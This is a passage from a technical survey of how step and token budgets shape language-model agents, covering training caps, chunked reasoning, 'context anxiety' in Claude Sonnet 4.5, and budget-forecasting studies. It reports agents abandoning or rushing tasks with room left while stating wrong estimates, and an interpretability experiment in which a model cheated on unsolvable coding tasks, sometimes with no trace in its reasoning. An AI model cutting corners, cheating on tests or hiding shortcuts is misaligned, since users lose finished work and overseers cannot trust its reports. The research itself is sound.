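Fixed scores also have a weakness at tight budgets. Early in training, every run in a group may overspend and fail, and if they all get the same score, whether zero or −1, the model learns nothing. The rule with the lowest regret avoids this by adding a linear penalty, which ranks the runs by how far they went over budget. A linear penalty alone had the highest regret, perhaps because it was too weak. Under that rule, a successful run loses at most half a point, so even if it overspends, it always scores higher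 than a run that stops in time and fails.

Small differences in the table may not mean much. Lamb and colleagues trained most policies only once and give no confidence intervals for these averages. When they repeated the training for two rules, the three policies with the linear penalty differed by around ten points at intermediate budgets. Averaging over eight settings reduces this noise, but confirming the gap of about four points between stopping a run and letting it finish would take more repetitions.

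The training did teach the models to adjust to their step budget. Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model solved only 37% of AppWorld tasks within a stated budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one solved 19%. Under three of the better rules, the larger model learned to make about 1.9 app calls per step when it had ten steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when it had 32. A model trained on task success alone made about one call per step at every budget.

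Every test stated a budget. One measure counted successes after the budget had run out, but the agent could still see the budget messages, so the experiments can't show what these policies do without them. The closest evidence comes from tests with budgets somewhat larger than those in training. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model's success within budget kept rising beyond 29 steps, the largest budget it had trained on, but the tests stopped at 36.

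### Running past the training cap

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) used WebArena, a set of imitation websites, to test agents without that kind of clock. Each agent trained with a cap of 5, 10 or 20 steps. The agent with the five-step cap learned quickly, then got worse with further training. In tests it often stopped early, even though it was allowed to continue for much longer.

The training method discards rollouts that fail or are cut off by the cap, and makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely. Under a five-step cap, every example the model imitates ends within five steps. A task that takes eight steps supplies no examples, and the training data includes no successes that came from searching for longer.

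A long cap did not reliably help. In a larger experiment on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, the same study started from a model that solved 55.8% of tasks. Training with a fixed cap of 10 steps raised this to 59.1%, but a fixed cap of 30 lowered it to 45.2%. With the longer cap, the agent wandered, and the method reinforced aimless steps whenever the rollout happened to succeed. Raising the cap from 10 to 30 during training gave the best result, 64.8%. That agent first learned to finish in fewer steps, then used more steps as the cap rose.

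A short cap reduced the web agent's accuracy but not the Skywork model's. Skywork's mathematics problems included all the information needed to solve them, so the model could shorten its reasoning. A web agent often has to visit more pages to find the answer. This mattered less on simple sites, where *Thinking vs. Doing* found little difference between caps.

Raising the cap gradually during training is now a common compromise. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent whose limit rises in stages to 75 tool turns, because long rollouts early in training mostly prolong failures. The agent uses its tools more in the later stages. However, a 2025 study found that raising the cap in stages harmed a reasoning model's final performance. A higher cap also still gives the model no experience beyond the new limit.

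In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, one with a cap of 8,000 tokens and the other with a cap of 24,000. Unfinished responses scored zero. They then tested both versions with up to 128,000 tokens. Each version's accuracy rose with the number of tokens up to about its own training cap, then levelled off.

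The training cap may not be the only cause. Before this training, the model also stopped improving at about 32,000 tokens, the maximum length its developers recommend. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model stops improving because it finishes too early or because it reasons badly once the transcript is longer than any it has trained on.

### Carrying the work into a new context

In the same study, Aghajohari and colleagues trained another copy of the model to work in chunks. When the model has written 8,000 tokens, the program clears the context and starts a new one with the problem and the last 4,000 tokens. It also keeps the first hundred tokens of the first chunk, which may contain a plan. The model adds up to 4,000 new tokens and the process repeats. With five chunks, the total is

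$$8{,}000 + 4 \times 4{,}000 = 24{,}000$$

A correct final answer receives a reward of 1, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every chunk. If the model writes a useful intermediate result near the end of a chunk and later reaches the right answer, training makes that text more likely, even though the reward came in another context.

Like the bootstrapped treatment, this method does not score the end of a chunk as the end of the task. But the reward comes from what actually happens next, not from an estimate, as when a designer extends a robot's episode. The model also loses part of its state at each boundary, as in compaction. The overall cap still applies, so a response that is unfinished after five chunks scores zero.

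The chunked model matched or slightly outperformed the ordinary one within 24,000 tokens. Beyond that, its accuracy kept rising up to 128,000 tokens, more than five times its training cap. Some problems took it as many as 140,000 tokens to solve.

One likely reason is that after the first chunk, the model always sees between about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens of its own reasoning, whether it is in the second chunk or the twentieth. The length of this text drops back at the start of each chunk, so the model can't use it to work out how long it has been reasoning in total, although it may still be able to judge its progress from the content.

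Aghajohari and colleagues offer a similar explanation for a result they obtained with the original model, before training it themselves. The model kept improving for longer when they ran it in chunks of 4,000 tokens than in chunks of 8,000. They suggest that with the shorter chunks, it produced its end marker less often because it appeared to have more room. They did not test this directly, for example by changing the apparent length while keeping the rest of the context the same.

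Another 150 training steps with a cap of 96,000 tokens also helped. The chunked model then did at least as well within that cap as the earlier version had with 128,000, and its answers to one set of competition problems averaged 42,000 tokens. Chunked training also takes less computation, because the amount grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning instead of its square. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average length of 96,000 tokens would take seven months on a single H100 chip, compared with 27 months for ordinary training.

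When the context is cleared between chunks, the text carried over has to contain what the task needs. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, the model still improved during training but remained less accurate than with 8,000. The problem was clearer on crosswords, in larger models not trained in chunks, because clearing the context can delete words the model has already found. A model can often continue a mathematics problem from a few recent results, but a long software task may depend on a decision made hours earlier.

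*MEMENTO* (2026) teaches models to work with a reduced context through supervised training, using written examples instead of rewards. A model with 7 billion parameters did best when it learned first to reason, then to divide its reasoning into blocks while it could still see everything, and only then to work with earlier blocks hidden. Training on the block format from the start gave worse results than ordinary reasoning training.

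To pause a long run and resume it later, a trainer has to save the text and, if the agent edits files or runs programs, its working environment too. *Kimi K3* lists persistent rollouts and persistent sandboxes, the isolated environments in which the agent's code runs, as part of its system for training on million-token tasks. Saving this state lets the agent's task continue after a round of data collection ends.

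## Why do language-model agents stop early when they have room left?

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, is the best-known case of a language model acting on a limit it had not reached. Developers noticed that agents built on it could rush or abandon their work with ample room left in the context window. They found several remedies within months, but the cause is harder to establish because the model had information about how much room was left and Anthropic has published little about its training.

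### A window larger than the agent could fill

The software company Cognition makes a coding agent called Devin. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025), a post on the company's blog, reported that the new model raised Devin's planning performance by 18% and its score on end-to-end tests by 12%. The model also behaved differently enough from earlier ones that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design. A longer post, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, described the differences, and Nolan summarized it for Fortune in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

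As the model neared its context limit, it began to summarize its work and make quicker decisions. When it estimated that it was running out of space, it sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained and gave these estimates as precise figures. Cognition stopped the shortcuts by switching on a test version of the model with a million-token window and capping each run at 200,000 tokens.

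This could work through the model's token counter. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* lists a starting budget of 200,000 tokens in the standard mode and a million in the test mode. After using 150,000 tokens, an agent would therefore see 50,000 left in the standard mode but 850,000 in the test mode. With Cognition's cap, the count could never fall below 800,000. This resembles freezing a robot's clock near its full value, except that the token count could still fall by a fifth.

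Cognition's change is the closest thing to a controlled test of the behaviour, because the agent could use as much text as before and only the stated limit was different. But Nolan doesn't report the number of runs or the success rates, and the million-token version may have differed from the standard one in other ways.

The wrong estimates are puzzling because the model had an exact counter. The count goes out of date between tool calls, but an old count would make the model overestimate the remaining room rather than underestimate it. Perhaps the model did not rely on the counter when it stated a figure. It probably did receive the starting budget, since raising that budget changed its behaviour.

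### Summaries and fresh starts

Anthropic had the same problem in its own *harness*, the program that runs a model in a loop and supplies its tools. One agent turned a product description into a list of tasks, and a coding agent then built one feature at a time. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety was too strong for compaction alone to make it reliable on long tasks. It became reliable with a *context reset*, in which the harness cleared the context window and started a new agent with a written handover describing the state of the work and the next steps.

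A reset uses extra tokens and time and complicates the harness. It also depends on the handover, because the new agent can see only the decisions that the previous agent wrote down or left visible in the code. In a guide from October 2025, Anthropic suggested that developers consider a fresh context window instead of compaction, since Sonnet 4.5 was very good at working out the state of a project from its files. The new agent should read the progress notes, the list of tests and the record of code changes, then run a basic test before it adds anything.

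As a simpler remedy, the guide also advised developers whose harness compacts the history automatically to say so in the prompt and to instruct the model not to stop early over its token budget. Without that information, wrapping up near the limit is reasonable, because in many programs the session would end there. Anthropic did not report how often the instruction worked.

Anthropic says resets work because they give the agent a clean slate, which compaction doesn't. Both methods shorten the transcript, so its length can't be the whole difference. How close to finished the remaining text makes the work seem may matter more. A summary continues the same conversation, and an agent that was already hurrying may have written it. For example, the summary might describe the main features as finished and the rest as optional, although 160 of 200 tests still fail. The natural way to continue that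 text is to wrap up. A handover that instead lists the 160 failing tests for a new agent to fix reads like the start of a job.

The timing of resets may also contribute. Compaction usually begins when the window is nearly full, so before each summary the agent works through the stretch where it tends to hurry. A harness that resets between features can end a session well before then. Restarting the clock one step early protects the Last Moment agent in the same way. Anthropic did not report a test that separates timing from the content of the text, so either could account for the improvement.

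### The change with Opus 4.5

Anthropic's first account reported that the behaviour had largely disappeared in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the developers could drop resets and run a whole build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reported that the behaviour was gone entirely and the resets were "dead weight" when the developers ran Opus 4.5 in the harness they had built for Sonnet 4.5.

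Opus 4.5 probably didn't receive a running token count. Anthropic's list of the models that do doesn't include it, and neither does an earlier version from June, which had one more model, Sonnet 4.6. The comparison between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 therefore seems to have changed the model and removed the counter at the same time, so better training may not explain the improvement.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, which covers a later model, recommends against showing that model explicit counts of its remaining tokens. This suggests that a visible count contributes to early stopping. If Opus 4.5 avoided stopping early only because it had no count to react to, a developer who added a budget display to its harness could have brought the problem back.

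### Measuring stated worries

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic study of context anxiety, tested six language models on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle instead of using a coding agent. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Five disks need 31 moves, and twelve need 4,095.

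The models had to write out every move. Igbinedion and colleagues used 30 problems at each of nine sizes, from two to twelve disks, and 1,585 of the 1,620 runs were usable. Another language model judged each reasoning trace, looking for statements that the full answer would be too long to write. If a failed run contained such a statement, the researchers classed the failure as anxiety-driven. They attributed all other failures to a lack of capability.

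| Model | Failures classed as anxiety-driven | Accuracy at 8 disks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 41% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 29% | 64% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 34% | 66% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 61% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 55% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 22% | 61% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that made the problem famous, has one of the lowest shares in the study. The puzzle runs had little in common with the conditions in which Cognition saw the behaviour. Each run was a single answer without tools, so the model received no updates to its token count, and its transcript was far shorter than 200,000 tokens. Sonnet 3.7 had no running token counter, yet it often declined to write out long answers. The study may be measuring reluctance to produce a very long list, which need not have the same cause as an agent's rushing near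 the end of its context window.

To estimate the effect of a stated worry, Igbinedion and colleagues fitted the equation

$$Y = \alpha + \beta C + \mu_m + \gamma_d + \varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ records whether the judge found a worry. The terms $\mu_m$ and $\gamma_d$ allow for differences between models and between disk counts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.153, so runs with a stated worry were 15.3 percentage points less accurate. Among correct answers, those with a worry were about 2,300 tokens longer, or 54%.

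Igbinedion and colleagues also compared each model's estimate of an answer's length with the actual length. Models overestimated by about 24% in runs where they stated a worry and underestimated by 19% in the others. They propose that a model that predicts it will need too many tokens stops before making a serious attempt, and so makes its own prediction come true.

### Worry as a cause or a symptom

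The 15.3-point difference is a correlation, and the errors may lead to the stated worries. A model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may write a longer trace and then mention its length. Longer traces also give a model more opportunities to mention length, which could explain why correct answers with a stated worry are longer. Igbinedion and colleagues found that wrong answers with a stated worry also used more tokens than other wrong answers. If models were giving up before making a real attempt, those runs should usually be shorter.

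The equation doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty either. It assumes that the gap in accuracy between two models is the same at every puzzle size, but all six models solved every two-disk problem, while their accuracy at eight disks ranged from 22% to 61%. The size at which the puzzle becomes too hard varies by model, and expressions of concern about length also become more common as the puzzle grows. This could make the estimate too high or too low, depending on which models produce them.

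Comparing the six models gives little sign that concern about length is what limits them. Few of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failed responses mentioned length, but it had the lowest accuracy of the six. Nearly three-quarters of Sonnet 3.7's failed responses mentioned it, yet Sonnet did better than Gemini at eight disks. A model that mentions length may fail at about the same puzzle size as one that makes a mistake on move 90.

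The token estimates can't show that overestimation led to the worry, because the researchers asked for them after the model had answered. The prompt gave the model its finished answer without the reasoning and asked how many tokens the answer contained. This measures how well a model counts the tokens in text it can see. A forecast made before the attempt would be better evidence.

For the largest puzzle, the worry was sometimes correct. Igbinedion and colleagues put the length of one move at about 25 tokens for Claude models, so twelve disks require

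$$4{,}095 \times 25 \approx 102{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

The researchers had capped these models' output at 64,000 tokens. For DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, each move takes about 13 tokens and the full twelve-disk solution about 53,000. Under a cap of 60,000, this left less than 7,000 for anything else. A Claude model that declined to write out the twelve-disk solution was therefore right about its limit, although the study counts this as anxiety. The ten-disk solution would take about 26,000 tokens, so lack of room is a much weaker reason for declining to write it out.

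The automated judge's errors add further uncertainty. Three people labelled a sample of 50 traces, with moderate agreement (0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Compared with their consensus, the judge flagged 21% of the traces that contained no worry and missed 20% of those that did. If the same false-alarm rate applied to every model, the judge would flag about a fifth of failures even for a model that never mentioned length. The shares for o4-mini, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini are all below a fifth, so the error rate must vary between models or the sample must be unrepresentative. These shares are too uncertain to rank the three models.

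The method can also miss the behaviour that matters most to developers. It counts only worries that appear in a model's output, so when a model takes a shortcut and its output mentions no worry, the method records the shortcut as a lack of capability.

Igbinedion and colleagues repeated the study on a second task, in which the models had to find the shortest path through grids of up to 12 by 12 cells. Runs in which the model stated a worry were again less accurate. In the appendix, they present the patterns in answer length as alike across the two tasks, but they describe correct answers with a worry as shorter than the others on the grids, while in the Tower of Hanoi they were longer. It is also doubtful that the grid task needs long answers. They estimate about 7,000 tokens for the largest grid by assuming that the model redraws the grid after every move, but the prompt specifies only one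 short line per move, or about 24 lines.

### Training the worry away

The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence about cause, because it changed how often the worry appeared. Igbinedion and colleagues collected correct solutions to puzzles with even numbers of disks, from several strong models and from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model made by OpenAI. They discarded every trace that contained a worry about length and trained GPT-OSS-20B to imitate the reasoning in the rest. As a control, they trained another copy on the same amount of data drawn from all correct traces, including those with a worry. They then tested both copies on problems outside the training set:

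| Test, 30 problems each | Before training | Trained on traces without worry | Trained on all correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 3 disks | 29 solved | 29 | 28 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 5 disks | 23 | 25 | 14 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 7 disks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid, 5 by 5 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Grid, 7 by 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid, 9 by 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After training, the share of runs with a stated worry fell from 28% to 12% at five disks and from 63% to 34% at seven. This shows that stating the worry is a habit that a little training can change, even on puzzle sizes the model did not train on.

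The effect on accuracy was much smaller. At seven disks, about nine fewer runs in 30 contained a worry about length, but the model solved only one more problem. Most of the runs that had contained one would evidently have failed anyway. The trained model also wrote more before reaching a wrong answer, as many as 38,000 tokens, so its failed runs would cost more for a developer who pays by the token.

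The largest difference is between the two trained copies at five disks, where the filtered copy solved 25 problems and the unfiltered copy solved 14. Filtering the traces clearly mattered, but removing those that express worry about length probably also removes long and untidy ones, because correct answers with a worry were 54% longer in the main study. Another control, trained on short traces whether or not they mention length, could show which property helped. On the 5-by-5 grids, the filtered copy solved nine problems and the unfiltered copy solved seven, so most of the improvement there came from imitating correct reasoning of any kind.

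### Rival explanations

At least five causes could make a language model stop early. They differ in where the behaviour should appear and in whether it should change when a developer raises only the stated limit, as Cognition did.

| Possible cause | Where early stopping should appear | Effect of raising only the stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline learned in training | Near the limit that the model reads or infers | Less early stopping, if the model relies on the stated figure |
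| Poor estimates of length | Wherever the estimated need exceeds the estimated room | Less early stopping |
| Length penalties in training | At any point, even with a nearly empty window | Little change |
| Imitation of human text | Wherever the text suggests that time or space is short | Less early stopping |
| Plain difficulty | On hard tasks and in long transcripts | No change |

Cognition's result is evidence against difficulty as the main cause of Sonnet 4.5's haste, because raising the stated limit doesn't make a transcript shorter or a task easier. Long transcripts do make the work harder, and Anthropic's documentation warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows. Difficulty explains the Tower of Hanoi results much better, since accuracy fell steeply beyond six disks in all six models, including those that rarely mentioned length when they failed.

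Length penalties also fit Cognition's result poorly, since they would have taught the model to be brief whatever the size of its window. They do fit a related behaviour, in which agents compact their history long before they near a limit. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) let agents decide when to compact. When instructed to consider it only after using 85% of the budget, most models waited until about then. Without the instruction, a Kimi model's median first compaction came at 29% of a 128,000-token budget instead of 84%. A Claude Opus model, which hardly ever compacted under the instruction, did so without it at a median of 16%, or about 20,000 tokens, which is too early for a deadline to be a likely reason. The study suggests that many models are trained to keep their context short. It also calls early compaction context anxiety, but an agent that compacts early keeps working,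 so the term now covers behaviours that may have separate causes.

An agent could stop early because it underestimates the room it has left or because it overestimates the room it needs. Cognition found the first error in Sonnet 4.5, and Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that models make the second. An agent with 50,000 tokens left and 40,000 tokens of work to do would stop in error if it estimated the room at 30,000 or the work at 60,000. But language models don't generally overestimate the demands of a task. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can predict their own budget use, lists persistent optimism among their characteristic failures. When the researchers stopped each run as soon as the agent predicted that it could not succeed, they saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, so agents that predict failure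 are often right.

Language models may plausibly stop early because they imitate human text. They first learn from huge amounts of writing by people, who hurry before deadlines and shorten long lists with "and so on". Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* provides some evidence for this from inside Sonnet 4.5, where it describes patterns of activity that correspond to emotion words. The pattern for "desperate" became active deep in a coding session, when the model noted how much of its token budget it had used. Anthropic reports that the model acquired these patterns from its initial training on text, and that later training changed when they become active.

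The researchers also strengthened the "desperate" pattern while the model worked on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. The model cheated more often, sometimes with no sign of emotion in its written reasoning. This supports the concern that counting the worries a model states will miss some shortcuts. But the experiments dealt with cheating and blackmail, so they don't show that the same pattern makes an agent stop early.

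It is also unclear what such patterns represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the procedure with simple word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging these vectors matched 41% to 51% of stories to the correct emotion out of twelve, compared with about 8% for random guessing. So when an emotion can be read from a pattern, that may reflect vocabulary more than a concept of the emotion. This criticism doesn't apply to the cheating experiment, where the researchers changed the behaviour by changing the pattern.

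### What could have taught Sonnet 4.5 a deadline

A learned deadline fits Cognition's result well, and it has a precedent in *Thinking vs. Doing*, where web agents trained under a five-step cap often stopped early when they later had more steps. For a learned deadline to explain Sonnet 4.5's sensitivity to a stated budget, the training would have to be more specific, such as showing the model a counter and giving no reward for unfinished work. But a model can also react to a counter without such training. If it reads that 20,000 tokens remain, it can infer from general knowledge that it should finish soon.

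Anthropic has published one relevant statement about the training, in October 2025 documentation that describes Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as trained to use the token count precisely, so that they persist with a task until the very end. This stated aim is the opposite of what Cognition observed. The documentation does not describe the rewards, the tasks or how runs that reached the limit were treated.

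Training with that aim could still have taught the model to stop too soon. Suppose a finished task earns a reward of 1, a tidy partial result earns 0.8, and a run that hits the limit earns 0. A model that estimates a 30% chance of running out of room can expect 0.7 if it continues and 0.8 if it wraps up, so it should wrap up, even though it would finish the task 70% of the time. The less precisely it can estimate how much room it needs, the larger the safety margin this reward encourages. If the harness later compacts the history at the limit, hitting the limit no longer means losing everything, but the model may keep the margin.

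On the day Sonnet 4.5 was released, Kellogg (2025) suggested another source in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*. Kellogg guessed from the model's habits of writing files and summarizing near the limit that Anthropic had trained it inside Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Such training would have given the model experience of sessions that end in a summary, but Kellogg inferred it from the same behaviour it is meant to explain. No public evidence shows which part of Sonnet 4.5's training, if any, caused it to stop early.

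## Does showing a model its remaining budget help?

An agent planning around a limit needs to know how much of its budget is left and how much its remaining work will use. A counter shows only the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a counter and still underestimated how much it had left, so showing a model the correct figure doesn't guarantee a sensible plan. Whether a counter helps depends on how well the model can estimate both amounts without one, and on what happens when the count reaches zero.

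### Estimating how much room is gone

In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 50 prompts of varying length and asked how many tokens each contained. For the longer prompts, the guesses clustered on a few values, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400. Shao and colleagues suspect these values reflect token counts in the models' training data. GPT-5.4 came closest to the true lengths, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low.

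A model that underestimates how much context it has used will overestimate how much is left. Cognition reported the opposite error in Sonnet 4.5, so there may be no single correction that works for every model.

The models estimated a prompt's length more accurately when it stated the exact token count so far at 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, and later counts helped more. For example, a model that always guesses 20% too low will estimate a 10,000-token prompt at 8,000 tokens. If it reads an exact count after 7,500 tokens, it has to estimate only the last 2,500, and the same bias gives a total of 9,500. A counter that updates after every tool call keeps the error small in the same way.

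A model can also act on a count if its instructions specify what to do. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 worked on 30 long research questions with a budget of 48,000 tokens, and every tool result included the current size of its context. Adding an instruction to compact whenever the size passed 16,000, 24,000 or 32,000 tokens was enough to change when the model first compacted. The model only had to compare two numbers to follow this instruction, without making a forecast.

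### Forecasting the work that remains

*BAGEN* tested whether agents can predict how much more they will use. The researchers recorded an agent doing a task with no budget limit. They then replayed the recording up to each turn, added a summary of how much the agent had used, and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. Since the summary gave the amount already used, the errors were in estimating what was still needed.

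The study covered five models and four environments. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, Search-R1 has questions that take several searches to answer, and SWE-bench consists of real software issues. The fourth environment is a simulated warehouse, where the budget is money, time and storage space instead of tokens or turns. The table shows how often the predicted range contained the true remaining amount in successful runs.

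| Environment | Lowest of the five models | Highest of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 8.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 46.4% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Search-R1 | 0% (Qwen3-235B) | 36.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| SWE-bench | 6.5% (Qwen3-235B) | 44.3% (GPT-5.2 Instant) |
| Warehouse | 17.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B) | 50.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, and at every stage of a run, the models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that later failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

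An exact count of the remaining tokens does little to help an agent that underestimates how many tokens a job will take. If the agent has 50,000 tokens left and expects a 60,000-token job to take 30,000, it will start the job and run out before finishing.

This optimism does not necessarily conflict with the reports of agents that stop early, because BAGEN asked its questions about recordings, and the answers had no effect on the run. A model could predict success when asked and still take shortcuts in its own work. Igbinedion and colleagues found errors in both directions, although they asked about the length of answers that the models had already written.

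Training improved the forecasts, though unevenly. On Sokoban, a model with 7 billion parameters correctly predicted whether a run would succeed only 25.5% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to about 90%. The model's predicted ranges contained the true amount 10.5% of the time at first and 47% after further training with rewards. Training with rewards alone collapsed, and the model either classified every task as impossible or gave answers in an invalid format. Models trained on one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their reward when tested on another.

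For some budgets, a harness could make the forecast itself. The warehouse task always lasts 12 turns, so if an agent has spent $20,000 after four turns, the harness can extrapolate that it will spend another $40,000. The models usually beat simple extrapolation at predicting storage space, but often did no better at predicting cost. Extrapolation is harder for a coding task because nobody knows in advance how many turns it will take.

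### A counter with and without an instruction

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, researchers at NVIDIA gave four models a live display of how full their context was and let them compact it by replacing any stretch of their history with a summary. The models could later retrieve the original from an archive. For comparison, a conventional harness compacted the history automatically when it reached 80% of the budget, and kept the initial instructions and the ten most recent events.

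The main test had 90 questions about US federal finances that required the agent to search and read long documents. A second test used 22 machine-learning competitions. Budgets ranged from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, with the smallest used to simulate much longer tasks.

Self-management helped some models greatly when space was limited. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 21% under the conventional harness. Kimi K3 scored about the same under both (43% and 41%), but processed 36 million input tokens instead of 62 million. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the display, because every self-managing run included a display and also gave the model control over what to summarize.

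The researchers removed the instruction to consider compacting only at 85% of the budget and left the display in place, so the study isolates the effect of that instruction.

| Model | First compaction with the instruction | First compaction without it | Accuracy without it, at budgets of 128,000 tokens and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | About 84% of a 128,000-token budget | 29% | About 8 points below the conventional harness |
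| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83% of a 256,000-token budget | 40% | About 8 points below the conventional harness |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Almost never compacted | 16% of a 128,000-token budget | No comparable change |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Near the 85% mark | Smaller change than for Kimi and DeepSeek | No comparable change |

Without the instruction, Kimi typically began to summarize its history after about 37,000 tokens, with about 91,000 still free. The display showed how much space was left, so a lack of that information doesn't fully explain the early compaction. The models lacked a rule for when a full context becomes a problem.

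The lower scores are plausible because a summary loses detail that the agent could still have kept in full. But 8 points on a 90-question test is about seven questions, and the researchers caution that small differences may not be significant. They also don't know how the models were trained, so they can't explain why GPT-6.1 Sol handled its context so well.

### A warning that space is running out

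The harness also added a warning when the context approached its limit. In runs with a budget of 64,000 tokens, the researchers followed each model from the first warning until it either compacted its history or gave a final answer. Opus 5.5 mostly gave an answer. The other three mostly compacted, often after a preparatory step. GPT-6.1 Sol first read the instructions for the compaction tool in 69% of cases, and DeepSeek first inspected its history in 46%. Kimi compacted immediately in 49%.

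Opus could have lifted the limit in the warning by making room with the same tool. Its response resembles Sonnet 4.5's haste, but it may sometimes have answered because it had enough evidence. Under the standard instruction, it also rarely used the tool at all, compacting in only 4% of tasks.

At small budgets, Opus scored lower when it managed its own context than under the conventional harness. Hasty answers may have contributed, but the way the harness handled an overfull context may have too. The harness deleted the oldest events and tried again, and after three failed attempts it counted the answer as wrong, so an agent that neither compacted its context nor finished in time could lose evidence it needed.

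### When the run really ends

A budget counter should be most useful when running out of budget means losing the work. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of items to label, far too many to send to a large language model one at a time. Each agent had to build something that took less compute, such as a small classifier or a program, within ten hours and 5 million tokens, with each output token counted as two. The agent could check its remaining time and tokens whenever it wanted, and was told that the harness would stop the run when either ran out.

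Of 60 runs, 21 reached the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required answer file. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it had to monitor its budget, then launched a script that labelled thousands of items through calls to its own model. The budget ran out soon afterwards. A counter that the agent checks only between actions can't warn it during an action like this. If each item used 600 tokens (an invented figure), 5,000 items would use 3 million tokens between readings.

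Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget, but without stopping agents that went over it. They used the new results to recalculate the average for each model and task. The table compares some of these averages with the model's *zero-shot* score, which the model gets by labelling a sample of items one at a time.

| Model and task | Average with forced stopping | Average after the reruns | Share of zero-shot score after the reruns |
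|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 | Over 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 | About 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, judging search results | 0.198 | 0.272 | About 49% |

Some agents clearly lost a lot by running out of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's original 0.500 for detecting AI-written text is the score for delivering nothing, so much of its gain may come simply from submitting an answer. But across all 60 runs, 47 still fell clearly short of the model's zero-shot score, compared with 48 before, so most of the weak results had other causes.

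The reruns also started from scratch, and the researchers repeated only runs that had hit the limit, so some would probably have improved by chance even with forced stopping. The agents still had a stated budget, so the experiment can't show how they would have planned without one. It also didn't include agents with no way to check their budget. Comparing against such agents would directly test whether a counter helps.

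Some agents stopped early for reasons unrelated to the budget. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened an input file with millions of items, but the file viewer displayed only the first 49 lines. The model overlooked a notice that there was more to read, gave 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. A budget counter would not have corrected its mistake about the amount of work.

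### Running out and giving up

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents that responded to difficulty in opposite ways. Government institutes from several countries tested them on computer-security challenges, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On Cybench, a hard set of challenges, Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. Model F reached it in only 19% of its failed attempts, and usually called a tool to give up long before that point.

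Model E, the more persistent model, gained little from persisting. In the standard set-up, it solved about 10.5% of the Cybench challenges and Model F about 8.2%, but the difference could reflect ability rather than persistence. Doubling Model E's limit to 5 million tokens hardly changed its success rate. In 28.9% of its attempts, it repeated exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row, compared with 12.4% for Model F. Giving up can therefore be sensible when an agent is making no progress, even if it has a large budget left.

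Seah and colleagues also used the recorded attempts to estimate success under smaller token limits, counting an attempt as successful only if it had solved the challenge within the limit. This assumes the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller limit, which may not be true if it can see the limit. It might take a shorter route and succeed, or skip necessary steps and fail. Developers have to run the agent with a visible budget to learn how that budget changes its performance.

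### What vendors now offer

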